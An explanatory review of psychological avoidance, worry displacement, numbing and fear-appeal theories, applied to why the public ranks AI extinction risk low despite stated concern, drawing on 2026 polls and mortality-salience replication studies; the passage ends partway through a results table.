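# Psychological avoidance and issue displacement in public attention to long-term technological risk

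## What is being explained, and how it is measured

Psychological avoidance and issue displacement are two explanations of why people give little priority to dangers they say they fear. Avoidance means turning away from information or thoughts about a threat because they are unpleasant, without rejecting the threat as false. Displacement means that the rise of one issue reduces people's worry about another, their attention to it or their support for action on it. Most evidence on both is about older dangers, chiefly death, climate change and nuclear war. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer case. Many researchers regard it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

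In September 2026, five weeks before the congressional elections, 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One might expect such a threat to outrank other issues, but when the polling firm Gallup asked voters in October what mattered to their vote, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

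### Concern, attention, salience, support and action

Some of the puzzle comes from treating different measurements as one. *Concern* is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks directly about an issue. *Attention* is the time and thought they give it. *Salience* is how high they rank it against other issues. *Policy support* is stated approval of a specific measure, such as a law requiring safety tests. *Action* is what people do, such as how they vote, where they send money, and whether they write to a legislator.

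Maria, an invented respondent, is a hospital receptionist in Ohio. When a pollster asks how concerned she is that AI could threaten human survival, she sincerely answers "very." She has read perhaps two articles about it this year. Asked which issues matter most to her, she names her rent and her mother's health insurance. She supports compulsory safety tests for AI companies, and would have supported them just as readily if the pollster had asked about them first. She has never contacted anyone about AI risk, and in November she votes based on healthcare. Maria is high on concern and policy support but low on attention, issue priority and political action, and her answers are consistent with each other. A month of news about chatbots could raise her attention without changing her concern.

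Concern is the easiest of these answers to give, since a respondent can be very concerned about many things at once. The Quinnipiac question also made concern easier to express by asking about AI systems that "could potentially" threaten survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys on general attitudes to AI and found that wording affects the results. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer between excitement and concern, 37% chose it. The levels of negative and positive views varied across the surveys, but negative views were more common in all five.

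Salience is harder to measure, and the question format matters even more. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an October 2026 survey in which 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. A few months earlier, the magazine The Argument let registered voters name only two top issues, and AI got 6%. The populations and dates differ, but much of the gap is probably because the first survey didn't limit the number of issues and the second did.

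Surveys usually measure public attention with an open question that George Gallup developed in the 1930s, in which people name the most important problem facing the country today. This wording makes people less likely to name a threat that is global and lies in the future. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) measured this effect in *Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities*. In September 2009 they randomly assigned 906 American adults to four versions of the question. With the traditional wording, 49% named the economy or unemployment and 1% named global warming or the environment. The environment's share rose to 7% when the question was about the world today and to 14% when it was about the world in the future. When people were asked for the most serious problem the world would face if nobody did anything to stop it, 25% named the environment, more than named anything else, and 10% named the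 economy. A telephone survey and a separate internet survey found nearly the same increase for the environment, from 1 or 2% to 21%.

So an issue can be named by only 1% of respondents in a standard poll even though a quarter of the public would call it the most serious future problem. AI's low rank in election polls, which ask about this year's vote, may be partly due to the same effect. But the future-oriented wording makes little difference for some dangers. Mentions of nuclear weapons, an older potential threat to civilisation, rose only from 0% to 2%.

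Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argues that the question also mixes up how much people care about an issue with how badly they think things are going on it. He treats an "important problem" as the product of the weight *I* that a person attaches to an issue and the size of the problem *P*, which is the distance between what the person wants and what the person is getting. The most important problem is the issue with the largest *I* × *P*. Suppose Maria gives the economy a weight of 0.4 and AI a weight of 0.3, with other issues sharing the rest. She scores the economy as a problem of size 3 and AI as a problem of size 5, so AI leads by 1.5 to 1.2. If prices then jump and the economy becomes a problem of size 7, its score rises to 2.8 and AI drops to second place, even though AI's score is still 1.5.

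Maria is no less worried about AI than before. AI's rank fell because something else rose, so a falling rank is poor evidence of displaced worry. Asking people for the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" hardly helps. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared the two versions, found the answers strikingly similar, and concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive".

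An issue's rank is also a poor guide to which policies people want. Jennings and Wlezien (2015), in *Preferences, Problems and Representation*, compared answers to the "most important problem" question with opinions on government spending over time and found that the two corresponded poorly. A policy can have broad support even when the issue decides almost nobody's vote. In the same Quinnipiac University Poll, for example, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

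### Four reasons a threat may rank low

Once the measurements are clear, at least four explanations remain for why people call a threat grave but rank it low. They may not really believe in it, or they may believe in it but reasonably put other things first. Other issues may have crowded it out (displacement), or people may avoid thinking about it (avoidance). The first two explanations involve neither avoidance nor a limit on how much people can worry, so a study must rule them out before claiming to have found avoidance or displacement.

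Disbelief is the easiest explanation to check, because researchers can ask people how likely they think the event is. Someone can be "somewhat concerned" about an event and still think it very improbable, so the 73% figure doesn't show whether people believe it will happen. A better test compares belief and issue ranking in the same people. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) polled 3,008 registered voters, and 27% of them said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. A quarter of the whole sample held that view and still left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves only about 2% who held it and ranked AI in their top two, or roughly one believer in thirteen. Among everyone else the rate was about one in eighteen, and rounding could explain the difference. If disbelief were the main reason for AI's low rank, believers should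 have ranked it much higher than other voters did. However, ticking "likely" on a survey is easy, and some of those voters may not hold the belief in a way that would affect what they do.

A person who accepts the threat may still have good reasons to rank it below other concerns. Rent is due this month, and a vote may affect insurance premiums, while it is unclear which candidate would make AI safer. In a study of how the pandemic changed views of a slower hazard, *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* treats this as a distinct process called "rational prioritization", in which people compare several risks and deliberately rank the chronic one lower for a time. Someone who does this should still express worry when asked, be willing to read about the threat, and move it up the list when it comes closer or a remedy appears. The respondents of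 Yeager and colleagues fit that description fairly well, since many of them named a future problem when the question turned to the future.

If one worry displaces another, concern about the older issue should fall in the same people whose new worry has risen, and it should fall most where the new worry has grown most. A general decline in concern could have many other causes. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) collected data suited to this test for *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*. They surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after COVID-19 had arrived, and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. The "finite pool of worry" in their title is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry. A related hypothesis holds that attention is limited. Testing it requires measuring what people read,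 search for and talk about, since their attention may shift while their worry stays the same.

Avoidance requires different evidence. A study must show that people who accept the threat decline available information about it. Health research has many examples. *Developing a framework for understanding health information behavior change* cites surveys in which 21% of college women chose not to learn their risk of breast cancer, and 29% of Americans said they would avoid seeing a doctor even when they suspected they should go. The second figure comes closer to meeting the definition, because these people already suspect that something is wrong.

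Much avoidance is harder to see than a missed appointment. *Healthcare Information Avoidance in the Context of Caring for a Child* distinguishes active avoidance, such as leaving a conversation, from passive avoidance, such as never asking a question for fear of the answer. A person can also avoid information mentally, by not paying attention to it. Clinicians sometimes mistake these behaviors for denial, but a parent who asks no questions may fully understand how ill the child is. Researchers have trouble identifying passive avoidance because it looks the same as boredom. A voter who scrolls past an article on AI and extinction may be protecting her peace of mind, or she may find the article dull.

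One way to tell psychological avoidance from boredom is to check whether people avoid information more when it distresses them more. *Dealing With the COVID-19 Infodemic*, a survey of about 1,050 people, found that distress caused by information about the virus was the strongest predictor of avoiding it, ahead of distrust of the sources. This favours avoidance over boredom, but it is a correlation, and people who already shun the news may find it more upsetting when it reaches them. An experiment that varied how frightening the information was but kept its usefulness constant would be more convincing.

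### Terms for reading the studies

In an experiment, *random assignment* means that chance alone decides which participants get which treatment. The *control group* gets a comparison treatment that lacks the element being tested. For example, terror management theory holds that people defend themselves against awareness of death by suppressing it and by clinging to their worldview and self-esteem. In the standard experiment on this theory, as *Are we truly special and unique?* describes it, the experimental group answers two open questions about their own death, and the control group answers similar questions about another topic. Because participants are assigned at random, the groups should differ at the start only by accident, so researchers can attribute a reliable difference afterwards to the questions about death.

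Researchers cannot randomly assign a pandemic or a war, so the best available tool for studying their effects is often a *panel survey*, which questions the same people at two or more dates. Two separate polls can show that average concern fell, but not whether it fell among the people who acquired a new worry. How respondents are recruited also affects the results. Roser included only surveys that drew respondents at random from the population and excluded panels that anyone can join. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's randomly recruited panel.

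*Preregistration* means that researchers file their hypothesis and analysis plan before they see the data, so that they cannot try many analyses and report only the one that worked. Otsubo and Yamaguchi (2023), in *No significant effect of mortality salience on unconscious ethnic bias*, preregistered an experiment with 895 Japanese adults and found that reminders of death had no effect on the bias they measured. Results like this are often hard to publish, so positive findings are overrepresented in journals, a distortion called *publication bias*.

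Missing results, and results adjusted to look stronger, can greatly distort an average effect. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) pooled 64 results on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34. After several statistical corrections for these problems, the estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15, so it is unclear whether any effect exists.

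Those numbers are on nearly the same scale as *d*, the most common measure of effect size in experiments. *d* is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals' scores spread around the average. The other common measure, *r*, is a correlation. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation, and its square is the share of the variation in one variable that goes along with variation in the other.

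*Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of more than 600 experiments with reminders of death, advises researchers who repeat these experiments to expect an effect of *r* = 0.18. At that size, being reminded of death accounts for about 3% of the variance in people's responses (0.18² ≈ 0.032). By comparison, distress in the COVID-19 survey accounted for about 9% of the variance in avoidance, an *r* of roughly 0.30.

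With two groups of equal size, *r* = 0.18 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.37. On a worry scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2.5, the group averages would differ by 0.9 points. A person picked at random from the group with the higher average would score higher than a person picked at random from the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size at the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher needs nearly 120 people in each group. According to the review, most of the experiments in this literature were too small for the effects being studied.

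## Theories of why people set distant threats aside

Theories differ on why a threat that people accept as real affects them so little. According to terror management theory and research on information avoidance, people would feel the danger strongly if they did not protect themselves from the feeling. According to theories of displacement, people have a limited amount of worry or attention. According to theories of numbing and distance, a huge or remote danger never produces much feeling. Which explanation is right affects how to warn people about AI. If distance is the obstacle, warnings should be more vivid, but if people are already defending themselves against fear, vivid warnings could make them turn away.

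### Keeping death out of mind

Terror management theory began with the anthropologist Ernest Becker's book *The Denial of Death* (1973). Becker reasoned that fear of death keeps people alive by making them guard against danger, but would disable them if they felt it all the time. Webb (1998), in *Ernest Becker and the Psychology of World Views*, quotes his central claim that "the fear of death cannot be present constantly in one's mental functioning." In Becker's view, people therefore repress the fear, and doing so takes continuous effort.

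Most academics of the time dismissed Becker's ideas as untestable or speculative. Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski, three experimental psychologists who came across his books in 1980, disagreed, and in 1986 they published a version that experiments could test. Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski (1998), in *Tales from the Crypt*, set out the reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. Humans share with other living things a drive to stay alive, but they also know that they will die and that death could come at any time.
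2. This knowledge would terrify them if nothing held it in check.
3. Cultures supply worldviews, which are shared beliefs that give life meaning and offer some form of immortality. It may be literal, as in heaven or reincarnation, or symbolic, as when a person's work outlives them.
4. Only people who meet the culture's standards qualify for immortality. Self-esteem is the sense of meeting them, so it calms the fear of death.

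Solomon and colleagues trace the link between self-esteem and death to childhood. A small child feels safe because its parents love it unconditionally. As the child grows, the parents' affection comes to depend on good behaviour, and the child learns to associate being good with being safe. When the child realises that parents cannot prevent death, it begins to rely on meeting the culture's standards, rather than on its parents' approval, to feel safe.

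Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues (1990), in *Evidence for Terror Management Theory II*, describe worldview and self-esteem as two parts of an anxiety buffer that needs constant reinforcement. News of deaths weakens this buffer, and so do people with different beliefs, because their existence suggests that one's own worldview may be wrong. A reminder of death should therefore make people warmer towards those who share their worldview and colder towards those who challenge it.

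*A dual-process model of defense against conscious and unconscious death-related thoughts* (1999) later added the part of the theory closest to avoidance, a distinction between two kinds of defence. While people are consciously thinking about death, they use *proximal defences*, which deal with the thought directly. They suppress it, or push death into the distant future by denying that they are vulnerable. Once the thought has left conscious attention but still comes easily to mind, people use *distal defences*. They cling to their worldview and self-esteem, although neither has any logical connection with the danger.

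Suppose Maria, the receptionist from Ohio, opens an article on AI and extinction. She uses proximal defences when she closes it after two paragraphs and tells herself that such systems are many decades away. Half an hour later, when she is thinking about something else, she judges a politician from the other party more harshly than she would have that morning, which is a distal defence. Pyszczynski, Lockett and colleagues (2021), in *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, report that in experiments distal defences appear only after a delay and a distraction, unless the reminder of death is too brief for participants to notice, in which case they appear at once.

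Proximal defences include avoidance, denial and reducing the danger. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* gives the example of switching off a news report about COVID-19 deaths, which is avoidance because the viewer may fully accept that the virus kills. Someone who decides that the virus is no worse than flu is denying the threat. Pyszczynski and colleagues cite surveys in which 92% of people said they had followed the guidelines for avoiding infection to at least some extent, and they suggest that reducing the danger may have been the most common proximal response to the pandemic. So even according to the theory, conscious fear of death often leads to sensible precautions, at least when people know which precautions to take.

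The effect of distal defences depends on a person's worldview. Webb describes an experiment in which students who believed prejudice was wrong became less prejudiced after a reminder of death. Pyszczynski and colleagues report that in some studies everyone becomes more conservative, while in others conservatives and liberals move further apart. A meta-analysis found evidence of both effects, with somewhat more for polarisation. Wolfe and Tubi (2019) apply the theory to climate change in *Terror Management Theory and mortality awareness*, arguing that defences against thoughts of death can both limit and advance climate action.

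For AI, this suggests that a warning about extinction would make people who prize technological progress more hostile to safety rules and people who distrust large companies more supportive of those rules. Average support could stay the same even though both groups had reacted. Because the theory can explain shifts in either direction, it is hard to refute unless researchers measure people's worldviews before reminding them of death. Large replications have also cast doubt on the basic effect. Webb also mentions a finding that reminders of death affected only people who were thinking intuitively. If that is right, a voter who calmly weighs a law's drawbacks may show no effect.

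Human extinction is also an unusual reminder of death because it would end family, nation and the memories of others, which Pyszczynski and colleagues name as sources of symbolic immortality. A warning about extinction therefore threatens people's buffer against the fear of death as well as their lives, so the theory should predict stronger defences against extinction than against an equally likely death of one's own. The standard experiment can't test this prediction because it asks people only about their own death.

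### Running out of worry or attention

The idea of a finite pool of worry comes from a theory about how people cope with events. In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed that people draw on limited emotional resources that take time to renew, so they prefer to spread emotionally powerful events over time. On this view, someone due to receive two pieces of bad news would rather hear them on different days.

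Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, argued that worry about one risk reduces concern about others, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry." She also thought that worry moves people to act, so she concluded that campaigners who raised the alarm about global warming might weaken support for dealing with other dangers.

In its strictest form the hypothesis is an equation. If a person's worries have sizes *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on up to *w*ₙ, then

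*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ = *W*,

where *W* is the person's fixed total. Suppose Maria has 12 units of worry: 5 about rent, 4 about her mother's insurance and 3 about AI. If her landlord announces an increase and her worry about rent rises to 7, the other two must lose 2 units between them, although neither danger has changed. If a warning about AI raises that worry from 3 to 5 instead, rent and insurance must lose the 2 units.

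Weber's phrase "only so much capacity" fits a ceiling on worry better than a fixed total. With a ceiling, the sum of a person's worries can be anything up to *W*, so a new worry displaces others only in people who have already reached their limit. Everyone else becomes more worried overall. A study that averages across the whole population could miss the displacement.

A weaker version of the hypothesis predicts only a negative correlation between worries. A fixed total does imply one, but it may be very small. If all worries vary by the same amount and every pair has the same correlation, that correlation must be −1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of worries. It is −0.33 with four worries and about −0.05 with twenty, which is too small for most surveys to detect. A negative correlation also would not show that the total is fixed, because two worries can be negatively correlated for other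 reasons.

Some people may have a greater capacity for worry and so worry more about everything. This would create a positive correlation between worries across people, even if each person's total never changed. A panel survey avoids this problem because it follows the same people over time.

Weber's main evidence is an experiment with Argentine farmers, who planned their crops under two scenarios and rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, climate, the cost of supplies and crop prices. The second scenario added a forecast of unfavourable weather. Worry about climate rose and worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

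The fall in political worry is stronger evidence than the correlations, because it compares the same farmers under two conditions. The correlations could reflect differences in the farmers' circumstances, since a farmer with irrigated land has less reason to worry about drought and may have more reason to worry about taxes. But the fall doesn't show that total worry is fixed. If it were, worry about politics, supplies and crop prices would together have fallen by as much as worry about climate rose, and Weber reports a fall only for politics. The farmers may also have rated politics lower because it seemed minor next to the forecast, while still worrying about it as much as before.

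The finite pool of attention is a more modest hypothesis. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, define it as the idea that more attention to one threat means less attention to others. This is almost necessarily true of news coverage and reading time, since an hour spent on a war is an hour not spent on AI. Worry needn't work this way, because a person can stay worried about a relative's illness while thinking about work all day. Sisco and colleagues found such a difference during the COVID-19 pandemic, when attention to climate change fell but worry about it didn't.

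The theory of affect generalisation implies the opposite of a finite pool of worry. In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky published experiments in which people read a newspaper-style account of a death and then estimated how many people die from various causes. The account raised estimates for causes unlike the one described about as much as for similar ones. A sad story with no risk or death in it had almost the same effect. Johnson and Tversky concluded that the stories put readers in a bad mood, which made every danger seem larger. If worry works in the same way, a frightening report about AI should also make people more worried about climate change, crime and disease.

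Displacement and generalisation may both occur. Sotis (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, analysed surveys from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019 with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for populations of predators and prey. For environmental concern *E* and economic concern *K*, a simplified version is

d*E*/d*t* = *E*(*r*₁ − *c*₁*E* + *aK*)

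d*K*/d*t* = *K*(*r*₂ − *c*₂*K* + *bE*).

Here *r* is how fast a concern grows by itself, and *c* is how strongly it limits its own growth. The terms *a* and *b* describe how the concerns affect each other. If *a* is negative, economic concern displaces environmental concern, and if *b* is positive, environmental concern spreads to the economy. Sotis often found this combination, with the economy as predator and the environment as prey. She suggests a pyramid of worries, with the economy at the bottom, feeding on the others, and the environment at the top, where most other worries can displace it. If AI resembles the environment, an economic crisis would reduce concern about AI, but alarm about AI would not reduce concern about the economy.

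### Too large or too far away to feel

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton developed the idea of psychic numbing from interviews he held in 1962 with survivors of the Hiroshima bomb. Many of them had stayed clearly aware of what was happening around them but had soon stopped feeling anything about it. Lifton thought this protected them from feelings that would have overwhelmed them, and he later used the idea to explain how people live alongside nuclear weapons without much distress.

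The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the same term for a process that does not require overwhelming emotion. Just as people notice one added candle in a dark room but not in a bright one, they respond strongly to the first death but hardly at all to the difference between 10,000 deaths and 10,001. A simple model is *F* = *N*^α, where *F* is the strength of feeling, *N* is the number of victims and α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, human extinction, with 8 billion deaths, produces about 89 times as much feeling as a disaster that kills a million people, although it kills 8,000 times as many.

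In this formula, total feeling grows with the number of victims, but feeling per victim shrinks. Slovic has also proposed a more drastic version in which compassion peaks at a single victim and then falls as the number increases, so that a larger disaster can move people less than a smaller one. Under the first version, a warning of extinction from AI should produce at least a little more concern than a warning of a smaller catastrophe, while under the second it could produce less. If numbing is a defence, as in Lifton's account, people should feel more when the subject becomes less threatening to think about.

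Theories of psychological distance hold that people feel little about remote events because of how they picture them. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed in 2003 that people think of distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. Weber contrasts coastal flooding 30 or 50 years from now with a hurricane that will arrive tomorrow. She adds that concrete images carry emotional associations and abstract ones mostly don't. Later versions of the theory apply the same idea to events that are far away, affect socially distant people, or seem unlikely. Human extinction caused by AI can seem remote in several of these ways, because it would happen in the future, many people think it unlikely, and nobody has seen anything like it.

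Distance may not weaken support for rules, however. Liberman and Trope also found that when people make decisions about the distant future, they care more about how desirable a goal is and less about how difficult it will be. Someone may therefore approve of AI safety rules in principle while the drawbacks are far off, then have doubts when a particular law might delay a product or raise a price.

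Economists describe a similar pattern with hyperbolic discounting, in which people value a future benefit *A* at *A*/(1 + *kD*), where *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 0.5 per year, delaying a benefit from today to next year reduces its value by a third, but delaying it from year five to year six reduces it by only an eighth. Under this formula, safety measures look unattractive when their costs come now and their benefits come much later. But Weber calls hyperbolic discounting "mostly a restatement of the phenomenon, rather than an explanation," since it describes impatience without identifying the cause.

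Weber's own explanation is that people learn about dangers mainly from experience, and seldom feel alarmed by a danger they have never suffered from. She illustrates how experience differs from description with an experiment on two decks of cards. Every card in the safe deck paid $9. In the other, nine cards in ten paid $10 and the tenth paid nothing, so the average was also $9. Only 24% of people chose the safe deck when they learned what the decks contained by drawing cards, compared with 72% when they saw the odds in a pie chart. Those who drew cards gave the rare bad outcome too little weight, because most of their recent draws had been good.

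This experiment supports only half of Weber's argument. It suggests why decades without a catastrophe could make people complacent. But it also shows that people can give a rare loss more weight when they read a description of it than when they learn about it from experience, and they can learn about human extinction only from descriptions. Weber acknowledges that people often give small described probabilities too much weight, but sometimes ignore them, as when they decline subsidised flood insurance. It is unclear whether people overweight or ignore the risks of AI.

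Research on what makes hazards frightening gives another reason to doubt that people must be indifferent to the risk of human extinction from AI. Slovic and others found that people judge many hazards along two dimensions. *Dread* is high for catastrophes that people feel they cannot control, and *unknown risk* is high for hazards that are new and hard to detect. Weber thinks climate change fails to alarm people partly because gradual warming seems familiar and controllable. An AI system that escapes human control is neither, so by the same criteria it should frighten people. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned, which fits that prediction better than pure indifference does.

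### Choosing not to know, and fear without a remedy

Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein set out a general account of information avoidance in a 2017 review. A person actively avoids information if they know it is available and would decline it even if it were free. Standard economics has trouble explaining this, because free information can only improve a decision and people can ignore it if it doesn't help. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein propose that people avoid information because beliefs themselves make them feel better or worse. People may also avoid it for strategic reasons, for example because knowing about a problem would oblige them to act.

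According to the hedonic part of the theory, people seek information when the value of the better decisions it makes possible is greater than the distress they expect from it. Information about a lump in the breast is very valuable because early treatment can save a life, so people who avoid having one checked must expect great distress or misjudge the benefit. An article on AI and extinction has almost no such value for Maria, since she can see nothing she would do differently. Even slight unpleasantness is then enough to make her stop reading, and she need not be irrational or especially frightened.

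This account links avoidance to fear of death without relying on all of terror management theory. *Coping with mortality salience* cites a finding that cues of a terrorist attack raised death anxiety, which led people to avoid information, and that this avoidance reduced the polarisation of attitudes. Terror management theory more often predicts that reminders of death drive opposing groups apart. Polarisation may have fallen because people who stop following the news also encounter less partisan argument.

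In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model, which explains when a fear appeal leads to action and when it backfires. People first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small, they stop there and ignore the message. If it seems large, they become afraid and judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger by following the advice. If they doubt either, they try to control their fear instead, by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or dismissing the message as manipulation.

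The effect of more fear depends on efficacy. Suppose Maria rates the threat from AI at 8 out of 10 and her ability to do anything about it at 2. A more frightening article could raise her threat rating to 9, but this would push her further towards denial. An article that named a bill before her state legislature and explained how it would make AI safer might raise her efficacy enough that the same fear would lead her to phone her legislator. One weakness of the model is that threat and efficacy have no common unit, so it can't be used to predict how much efficacy is enough. A researcher can explain almost any failed message afterwards by saying that its efficacy was too low.

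Weber describes a different problem, which she calls the *single action bias*: people stop worrying about a risk once they have taken any protective step, whether or not it is enough. Farmers who were concerned about global warming in the early 1990s tended to change a farming practice, insure their prices or lobby the government, but rarely did more than one of these. In later research on Argentine farmers, those who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (*r* = −0.52) or to sign up for crop insurance (*r* = −0.47). The bias may not be the cause, since farmers with plenty of stored grain have less need of insurance. If the bias is real, someone who signs a petition on AI safety may feel that they have done their part.

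### What the theories predict about a warning of extinction

The original work on these theories is mostly about other dangers, so the predictions below are inferences from the mechanisms it proposes. They are about how a member of the public would respond to a credible report that AI could cause human extinction.

| Theory | Concern about AI | Attention to AI | Support for AI safety rules | Framing it would recommend |
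|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terror management | Rises, then falls as people suppress the thought or deny the risk | Falls soon after the warning | Rises or falls depending on worldview | Tie safety to the audience's values without dwelling on death |
| Finite pool of worry | Rises while other worries fall, until a new crisis reverses this | No direct prediction | Follows worry | Link AI to something people already worry about |
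| Finite pool of attention | No direct prediction | Rises until the next big story | Little change | Connect AI to current news and repeat the message |
| Affect generalisation | Rises together with other worries | No direct prediction | Rises, as may support for action on other dangers | Present AI alongside other dangers |
| Psychic numbing | Little higher than for a far smaller disaster, or even lower | Little higher than for a far smaller disaster | Little higher than for a far smaller disaster | Describe one identifiable victim |
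| Psychological distance | Stays low | Stays low | High in principle, lower when costs are near | Describe concrete harm, soon and close to home |
| Information avoidance | Little change, because people don't take in the warning | Falls, most of all among people who expect distress and see nothing to do | Little change | Give people a use for the information |
| Witte's model | Stays high if efficacy is high, gives way to denial if it is low | Stays high if efficacy is high, falls if it is low | Rises if people think the rules would work | Pair the danger with an effective measure and a way to help |

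The clearest contradiction is between the finite pool of worry and affect generalisation. If an experiment makes people more worried about AI, the first predicts less worry about climate change and the second predicts more. An average change of zero in climate worry wouldn't show which theory is right, because some people may have replaced one worry with another while others became more anxious about everything.

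The theories differ even more on the effect of vividness. Psychological distance predicts that a concrete, frightening description of an AI catastrophe will raise concern and keep people reading. Terror management and information avoidance predict that many people will turn away from it. In Witte's model, either can happen. An experiment could give people a vivid or a plain warning, and tell half of each group about a law that experts expect to work. If the vivid warning raises concern and keeps people reading whether or not they heard about the law, psychological distance is the better explanation. If it does so only among those who heard about the law, Witte's model fits better. Terror management would gain support if the vivid warning increased disagreement between people with different worldviews, but only after a delay.

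Research on dread and the theory of psychic numbing lead to different predictions about how fear changes with the size of a threat. A warning of extinction should frighten people more than a warning of a disaster with a thousand deaths if fear rises with catastrophic potential, but hardly more, or even less, if large numbers of deaths numb people. A study comparing the two warnings would have to state the same probability in both, because people may find extinction less believable and worry less about it for that reason alone.

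The theories also conflict over what happens when people are given something to do. Witte's model predicts that an easy, effective action makes people more willing to engage with the threat, while the single action bias predicts that they will take that action and then stop. Both predict that more people will take the first step, so a study that counts only signatures on a petition can't distinguish between the two theories. It would also have to record whether the people who signed did anything else in the following weeks.

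## Experiments that remind people of death

According to terror management theory, people defend their culture more strongly after thinking about their own death. The theory's predictions about extinction warnings depend on this effect, which researchers have tried to produce in hundreds of experiments. Early experiments often found it, but most of the large, carefully planned ones since then have not.

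### The standard experiment

An experiment might be presented as an online study of "personality and attitudes" and randomly assign some participants to write about death. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) give the usual wording of the two questions in *Registered Replication Report*. Participants describe "the emotions that the thought of your own death arouses in you," then write what they think will happen to them as they die and once they are dead. The control group answers the same questions about dental pain, which is unpleasant but not deadly, so discomfort alone shouldn't make the groups differ.

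Maria then rates her mood on 20 scales. This filler task gives thoughts of death time to leave her attention. According to the theory, people start defending their culture only after that. She then reads two short essays, one praising the United States and one attacking it, and rates each essay and its author from 1 to 9. If her ratings average 6 for the patriotic essay and 4 for the hostile one, her score is the difference, 2. If people who wrote about death have higher scores than the control group, researchers call this *worldview defence*. Some experiments instead ask people to set bail for an arrested prostitute. Researchers assume that prostitution offends American values and that people defending those values will set higher bail.

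In a well-known version that Jeff Greenberg and four colleagues published in 1994, Americans who had thought about their own death preferred the pro-American writer more strongly than those who had thought about watching television. In 2010 Brian Burke and colleagues pooled 277 experiments on reminders of death. *Not so terrifying after all* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) gives the average effect in those experiments as *r* = 0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variance in people's responses. A 2025 review advises researchers to expect an *r* of 0.18, which would account for about 3%.

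The early average was probably too high because the experiments were small. Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, ran an experiment with about 390 people per group, which they say is over 17 times the usual number, so a typical experiment had about 23. At that size, a difference is statistically significant only if the observed *d* is about 0.6 or more. If the true effect were 0.37, a result would be significant only when chance had inflated the observed effect, and journals that preferred significant results would mostly publish inflated estimates.

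### Large attempts to repeat the effect

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes a much larger attempt to repeat the 1994 experiment, in which 21 American laboratories tested more than 2,200 people. To test whether expert help makes a replication more likely to succeed, the organisers randomly assigned about half of the laboratories to design their own version from the published article. The rest followed a procedure that several of the original researchers had helped prepare. Neither group found the effect, so the project could not show whether expertise matters.

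*Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, by Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, reports an average effect of *g* = 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. The review's *r* of 0.18 corresponds to a *d* of 0.37. Since *g* and *d* are almost the same measure, the two results can be compared, and the top of the interval is less than half of 0.37.

Supporters of the theory raised two objections. One was that the laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and at least one of the original researchers said they would not have run the study then. Klein and colleagues accept that reminders of death might affect people only in certain political climates. If so, the effect is less general than the theory implies, and nobody could rely on it to predict how people would respond to a warning about AI.

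The other objection was about which data to include. Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski pointed out in 2020 that the preregistered plan called for at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory. When they analyzed only the laboratories that met this minimum, they found a significant effect. Some of the original researchers also expected the effect only among white, American-born participants, or only among those who also identified strongly with American culture.

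Hoogeveen and colleagues used Bayes factors to reanalyse the data under each side's rules and under their own. A Bayes factor of 5 against an effect means that the data are five times as probable if there is no effect as they are if all laboratories share the same positive effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can distinguish between evidence that there is no effect and a lack of evidence either way.

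| Rules for including data | Laboratories | People | Estimated effect (*d*) and 95% interval | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues, everyone | 17 | 1,544 | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) | 5.4 against an effect |
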